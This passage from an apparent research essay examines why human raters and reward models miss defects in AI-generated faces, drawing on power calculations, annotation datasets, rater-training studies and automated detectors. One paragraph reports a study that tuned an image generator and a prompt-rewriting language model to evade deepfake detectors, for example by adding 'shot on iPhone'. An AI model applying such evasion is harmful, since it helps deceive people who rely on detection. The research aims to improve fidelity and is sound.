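Suppose raters are right about 76% of pairs from their own group and 71% of pairs from the other, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.0 and 0.78. The number of independent judgments needed in each cell, meaning each combination of viewers and faces, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.388}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}220$$

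Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a nonexistent gap to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real gap (80% power).

If both groups of viewers have the same five-point gap, a test that combines all four cells needs about 610 judgments per cell. If only one group has the gap, the average gap halves and the test needs about 2,400 per cell. A gap in only one group is plausible, because the other-race effect in the Toronto memory test was more than twice as large for East Asian participants as for White ones.

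Real judgments are not independent. A careful rater does well on most pairs, and an obvious defect catches most raters. A common approximation multiplies the sample by

$$D = 1 + (m_r - 1)\,\rho_r + (m_i - 1)\,\rho_i$$

where $m_r$ is the number of judgments each rater makes in a cell, $m_i$ is the number of judgments each pair receives there, and $\rho_r$ and $\rho_i$ are the correlations between judgments that share a rater or a pair.

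*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, by Gray, Davis and colleagues, suggests a realistic range for $\rho_r$. Ordinary participants' accuracy on 80 pairs of faces had a standard deviation of 11 to 15 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 5.5 points, and the extra variation implies a $\rho_r$ of roughly 0.04 to 0.08.

If both correlations are 0.05, with 20 judgments per rater and 30 per pair, $D$ is 3.4 and each cell needs about 4,150 judgments. This requires about 210 raters from each group and 140 pairs of images for each group of faces. With two groups of raters and two of faces, the study needs about 16,800 judgments to test one defect at one size, which would take less than 50 hours of rating at ten seconds per judgment. The requirement is probably lower, because the same raters judge both groups of faces and both groups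 of raters see the same pairs, so some of the shared variation cancels.

Extra raters cannot make up for a shortage of images. If $\rho_i$ is 0.05, ratings of 20 pairs are equivalent to at most 400 independent judgments, however many people rate them. Ratings of five faces per group, roughly the number in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, would be equivalent to at most 100.

### Following the defects into a reward model

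The researchers then score the same pairs with a reward model and subtract each defective image's score from that of its defect-free version. Different reward models score in different units, so the researchers compare them by dividing the average gap for group B faces by the average gap for group A faces.

Suppose the reward model learned from raters in group A, who chose the sound image in 76% of pairs from their own group and 71% of pairs from group B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into score gaps of 1.15 for group A and 0.90 for group B, and dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 0.78. If the reward model's own ratio is also about 0.78, it has probably learned the raters' blind spot. A ratio close to 1 means the model also applies the penalty it learned on A's faces to B's. A ratio well below 0.78 suggests a weakness in the network itself. For example, if the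 model shrinks images before scoring them, the slight displacement of an ear may no longer be visible.

A stricter test is to train two copies of the reward model on the same pairs, one with group A's votes and the other with group B's. If the copies penalise the same defects differently, the difference must come from the votes.

Hong and colleagues showed with 202 pairs that such a test is practical, but comparing groups would require more. With 101 pairs per group, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about six percentage points, larger than the gap in this example. Averaging the score gaps uses more of the information than counting wins, so it may need fewer pairs.

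### Matching raters to images

The most direct way to help raters notice a flaw such as a malformed ear is to give each image to people who know that kind of face or scene well. Neither correcting scores for attractiveness nor rebuilding preference data by demographic group helps with this, because the first addresses what raters like and the second addresses who appears in the images.

For the distorted faces in the study by Zhou and colleagues, such matching would have raised accuracy from 73% to 78%. By the earlier calculation with a competing feature, that would reduce the distorted faces left after tuning from about 12% to 4.5%. The benefit could be larger for Ukrainian uniforms or shop signs in Tamil, because viewers without the right knowledge have little basis for judging them.

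But ethnicity is a crude way to choose these raters. White participants in Toronto scored about as well as East Asian ones on Chinese faces, and older viewers had no advantage with older faces. In the experiments by Gray and colleagues, both White and non-White participants tended to detect non-White synthetic faces better, so the images seem to have mattered more than the match between viewer and face.

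A developer could instead choose raters by how well they spot defects inserted into images. Unlike current entry tests, this would reveal errors that all raters make. It would also show which raters are reliable for which faces.

The developer would then have to keep raters who cannot see a defect from outvoting those who can. No published study appears to have tuned a generator on votes from matched raters and counted the remaining defects.

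### Marking defects instead of choosing a favourite

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), annotators clicked on every implausible spot in each image instead of choosing between images. Each click covered a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. Annotators also marked words in the prompt that the image got wrong, and rated plausibility, match with the text, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. Three people annotated each of the 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images in the dataset, RichHF-18K. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which describes a later model trained on these data, gives the total number of annotators as 27.

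PickScore's scores had almost no correlation with the plausibility ratings (0.01), even though it was trained on choices between images in the same collection. A network trained on the new annotations reached 0.69. Part of the gap arises because the comparison mixes images made from different prompts, whereas PickScore was trained only to compare images made from the same prompt. Its correlation with overall quality was also low (0.20), but still much higher than with plausibility, so choices of a favourite image seem to have carried little information about malformed bodies and floating lamps.

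Liang and colleagues then used their network to improve Muse, a different type of generator from those that had produced the annotated images. Muse made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and the researchers trained it further on the image with the highest predicted plausibility for each prompt, if that prediction was high enough. Six people compared images from the original and tuned versions for 100 new prompts. They found the tuned version more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%.

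Later datasets record more detail. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) describes a dataset in which 12 annotators outlined 18,202 defects in images from 13 generators and sorted them into seven categories, including physics and common sense. Sheng and colleagues added written explanations to their outlines.

The way researchers combine annotators' marks affects how well a study can correct blind spots. Liang and colleagues averaged the three annotators' marks, so a defect that only one person saw counts a third as much as one that all three saw. Sheng and colleagues had a panel of three people check the marks and kept every region the panel accepted, so a defect that only one annotator found got full weight if the panel accepted it.

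Quality control can also remove the most observant raters. Hu and colleagues excluded six of their 29 participants based on time spent on each image, consistency on 12 repeated images, and agreement with the majority. The majority criterion could count against a rater who sees what the others overlook.

Marking is also slow. Hu and colleagues' participants took about ten hours to go through 612 images, including repeats. That is roughly a minute per image, compared with six to ten seconds per pair in the timed samples from HPDv3.

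Even annotators who are looking for faults can mark only what they notice. Defect datasets may also contain too few faces to compare groups. Only 6% of the prompts in AGIDefect-4K concern people, which is about 240 images.

### Training raters

Training could help people notice more. Gray and colleagues gave some participants about five minutes of training. They showed them six faces from StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, and pointed out a flaw in each, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. These participants then practised with feedback. Across four experiments, the researchers tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 controls, with different people taking the trained and untrained versions.

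The pair task is closest to a rater's work. Participants saw a photograph and a synthetic face side by side and had to choose the synthetic one. The last column of the table shows the result of the earlier tuning calculation, with a $\beta$ of 0.25, when these answers are used as preference votes and the generator starts with equal numbers of synthetic-looking and natural-looking faces. The controls in the table are those recruited through the platform Prolific.

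| Participants | Right answers | Sensitivity, d′ | Synthetic-looking faces after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, untrained | 42% | −0.32 | 78% |
| Controls, trained | 48% | −0.09 | 58% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 54% | 0.18 | 34% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.58 | 9% |

After training, the controls no longer judged synthetic faces to be real more often than photographs, but they still performed no better than chance. Training also slowed people down, with the controls' typical time per pair rising from 2.2 to 4.1 seconds. In the pair task, super-recognisers' accuracy rose by more than ten points on 40 of the 80 synthetic faces but fell on 20.

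#### Overall impressions

A software update can remove the specific flaws that people are trained to spot, as Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, therefore directed people's attention to overall impressions instead. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists six: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

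All 45 participants improved on faces not seen in training, and mean accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at 50% or less. This fits the earlier finding that people misread these cues. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, and an online replication also succeeded. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, from UVic, whose researchers ran a replication, reports a rise of nearly 30 per cent after less than an hour of training.

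These gains are much larger than those from pointing out flaws, but they involve a different skill. A rater who has learned that generated faces look too symmetrical and bland can push a generator away from average faces, but may still miss a malformed ear or an impossible shadow.

#### Intelligence analysts

The third training study used whole scenes from diffusion models. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts. An expert gave them a 30-minute talk on the five kinds of error from the earlier study of photorealism, illustrated with 50 generated images and seven photographs. Half the analysts judged image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half judged the sets in the opposite order.

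The paper reports a gain of nine percentage points, mainly from photographs, but that figure comes from the wrong regression term. In this design, the term measures how much easier set A was than set B, and the effect of training cancels out. The other published coefficients allow each set to be compared with itself.

| Accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
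| Set B | 68% | 73% |

The real gain is therefore about 5.5 points, which is smaller than the headline figure. The same calculation gives about eight points for generated images and three for photographs, so the analysts mostly became better at recognising generated images. The paper's separate analysis of sensitivity avoids the problem by averaging over both orders. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, with a slight shift towards answering "AI-generated" that was not statistically significant. The reported gain of almost 40 points on portraits comes from the same regression term, so it does not show that portraits benefited most.

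Other training has made people more suspicious of real faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) divided 184 participants into a trained group and a control group. According to Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, the training improved detection of synthetic faces but lowered accuracy on real ones. Such suspicion would largely cancel out in pair comparisons.

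The analysts' optional comments suggest that the talk had limits. Before it, 20% of them mentioned physical errors such as inconsistent shadows or reflections. Afterwards only 7% did, although the talk had covered these errors. Comments about faulty objects and artificial textures became more common. The analysts also took an average of 27 seconds per image, far longer than preference raters seem to spend.

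#### Do the gains carry over?

None of the three studies shows that training on one generator helps with another. Gray and colleagues trained and tested people on StyleGAN3 alone. Dawel's team used StyleGAN faces, and she says the next step is to test other generators. The analysts' training and test images both came from 2024 or earlier versions of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Cues may even reverse between generators. Participants in Ivory and colleagues' experiment thought Firefly faces would stand out slightly more than real ones, so a rater who had learned to treat distinctive faces as real would make mistakes with Firefly faces.

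The evidence for non-White faces is thin but a little more encouraging. Gray and colleagues found no systematic difference in training gains between White and non-White faces, although only 20 of their 80 synthetic faces were non-White. Training on overall impressions is less certain to transfer to them, because it builds on work by Miller and colleagues, who found hyperrealism only for White faces.

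It is also unclear how long the gains last. Neither Gray and colleagues nor Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues retested participants later, though Gray and colleagues cite another training procedure whose effect lasted at least 20 days.

### Selecting gifted raters

In the pair task, untrained super-recognisers did better than trained controls, so selecting super-recognisers helped more than five minutes of training. Doing both helped most. Gray and colleagues doubt that super-recognisers succeed by spotting flaws, because super-recognisers gained about as much from the training as controls did. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports on another study that found a similar but slight advantage, which the study links to a sense that generated faces look too average.

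Super-recognisers are rare. Gray and colleagues required a score at least two standard deviations above the mean on three tests of face recognition. On a normal curve, about one person in 44 scores that high on a single test, so a developer who wanted 50 of them would have to screen well over 2,000 people.

People who do well on face recognition tests may not be good at spotting every kind of fault. The tests measure how well people remember and match faces, which is weak evidence of how well they notice errors in shadows, hands or shop signs. A developer who cares about those errors could insert similar ones into images and select raters by how well they detect them.

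### Adding a detector to the reward

An automated detector can penalize defects that raters' votes miss, but it has its own blind spots, which depend on how it was trained. A detector trained on people's marks inherits what those people overlooked. Hu and colleagues, for example, count it as a success that their network marks defects in a more human-like way than GPT-Image-1. A detector trained to distinguish photographs from generated images does not need anyone to see the defect, but it may rely on traces unrelated to fidelity.

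Hong and colleagues' artefact reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artefacts. They also tested it on a larger generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Tuning with HPS alone lowered that generator's realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, although it had raised the small version's score. Adding the artefact reward raised realism to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetics score to 0.58, from 0.65 with HPS alone. This supports the idea that preference tuning can make a weak generator more realistic and a stronger one less so, although the scores came from GPT-4o rather than people.

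*DiffDoctor* (2025) applies the penalty to individual pixels. A detector maps suspected artefacts, and training changes the generator to make the map as blank as possible. The map shows where the fault is, which a single score cannot do. But too much of this training degrades the images, as over-optimising a preference score does.

Ye and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev by rewarding it for evading two detectors. The tuned version also scored slightly higher than the original on HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, so realism and predicted preference did not conflict in this case. They also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts so that the resulting images would evade the detectors. It learned to add descriptions of natural flaws and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". With these prompts, GPT-5 chose the generated image over a photograph half the time. A blemish or the look of a phone camera can make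 a picture more convincing without correcting errors in ears or shadows.

Detectors also fail on particular generators. *REALIS* (2026) tested a detector called DMID on images from the SRPO version of FLUX. Given one of these images and one photograph, DMID would rank the generated one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of 2.0. Yet at its default threshold it caught only 35% of the generated images. The detector was sensitive enough, but its threshold was too strict for this generator. This would undermine a reward that acts only when the detector's score crosses the threshold, such as the system that Ban and colleagues used to cancel preference rewards. A reward that uses the full range of scores need not be affected.

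General-purpose vision-language models are not yet a safe substitute for human raters. On Sheng and colleagues' images, 15 of these models scored between 0.23 and 0.49 at telling defective images from flawless ones, where guessing gives 0.5. A small model trained on the human marks reached 0.65. The exact figures deserve caution, because scores far below 0.5 are hard to explain. Favouring one answer should not push a model below the level of guessing.

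A developer can measure some defects with a formula instead of a learned detector, for instance by comparing skin colour before and after an edit. For other defects, the developer can test a detector with the inserted defects, in the same way as a reward model. If the detector's score changes less for a displaced ear on one group's faces than on another's, adding the detector to the reward will leave more displaced ears uncorrected on the first group's faces.
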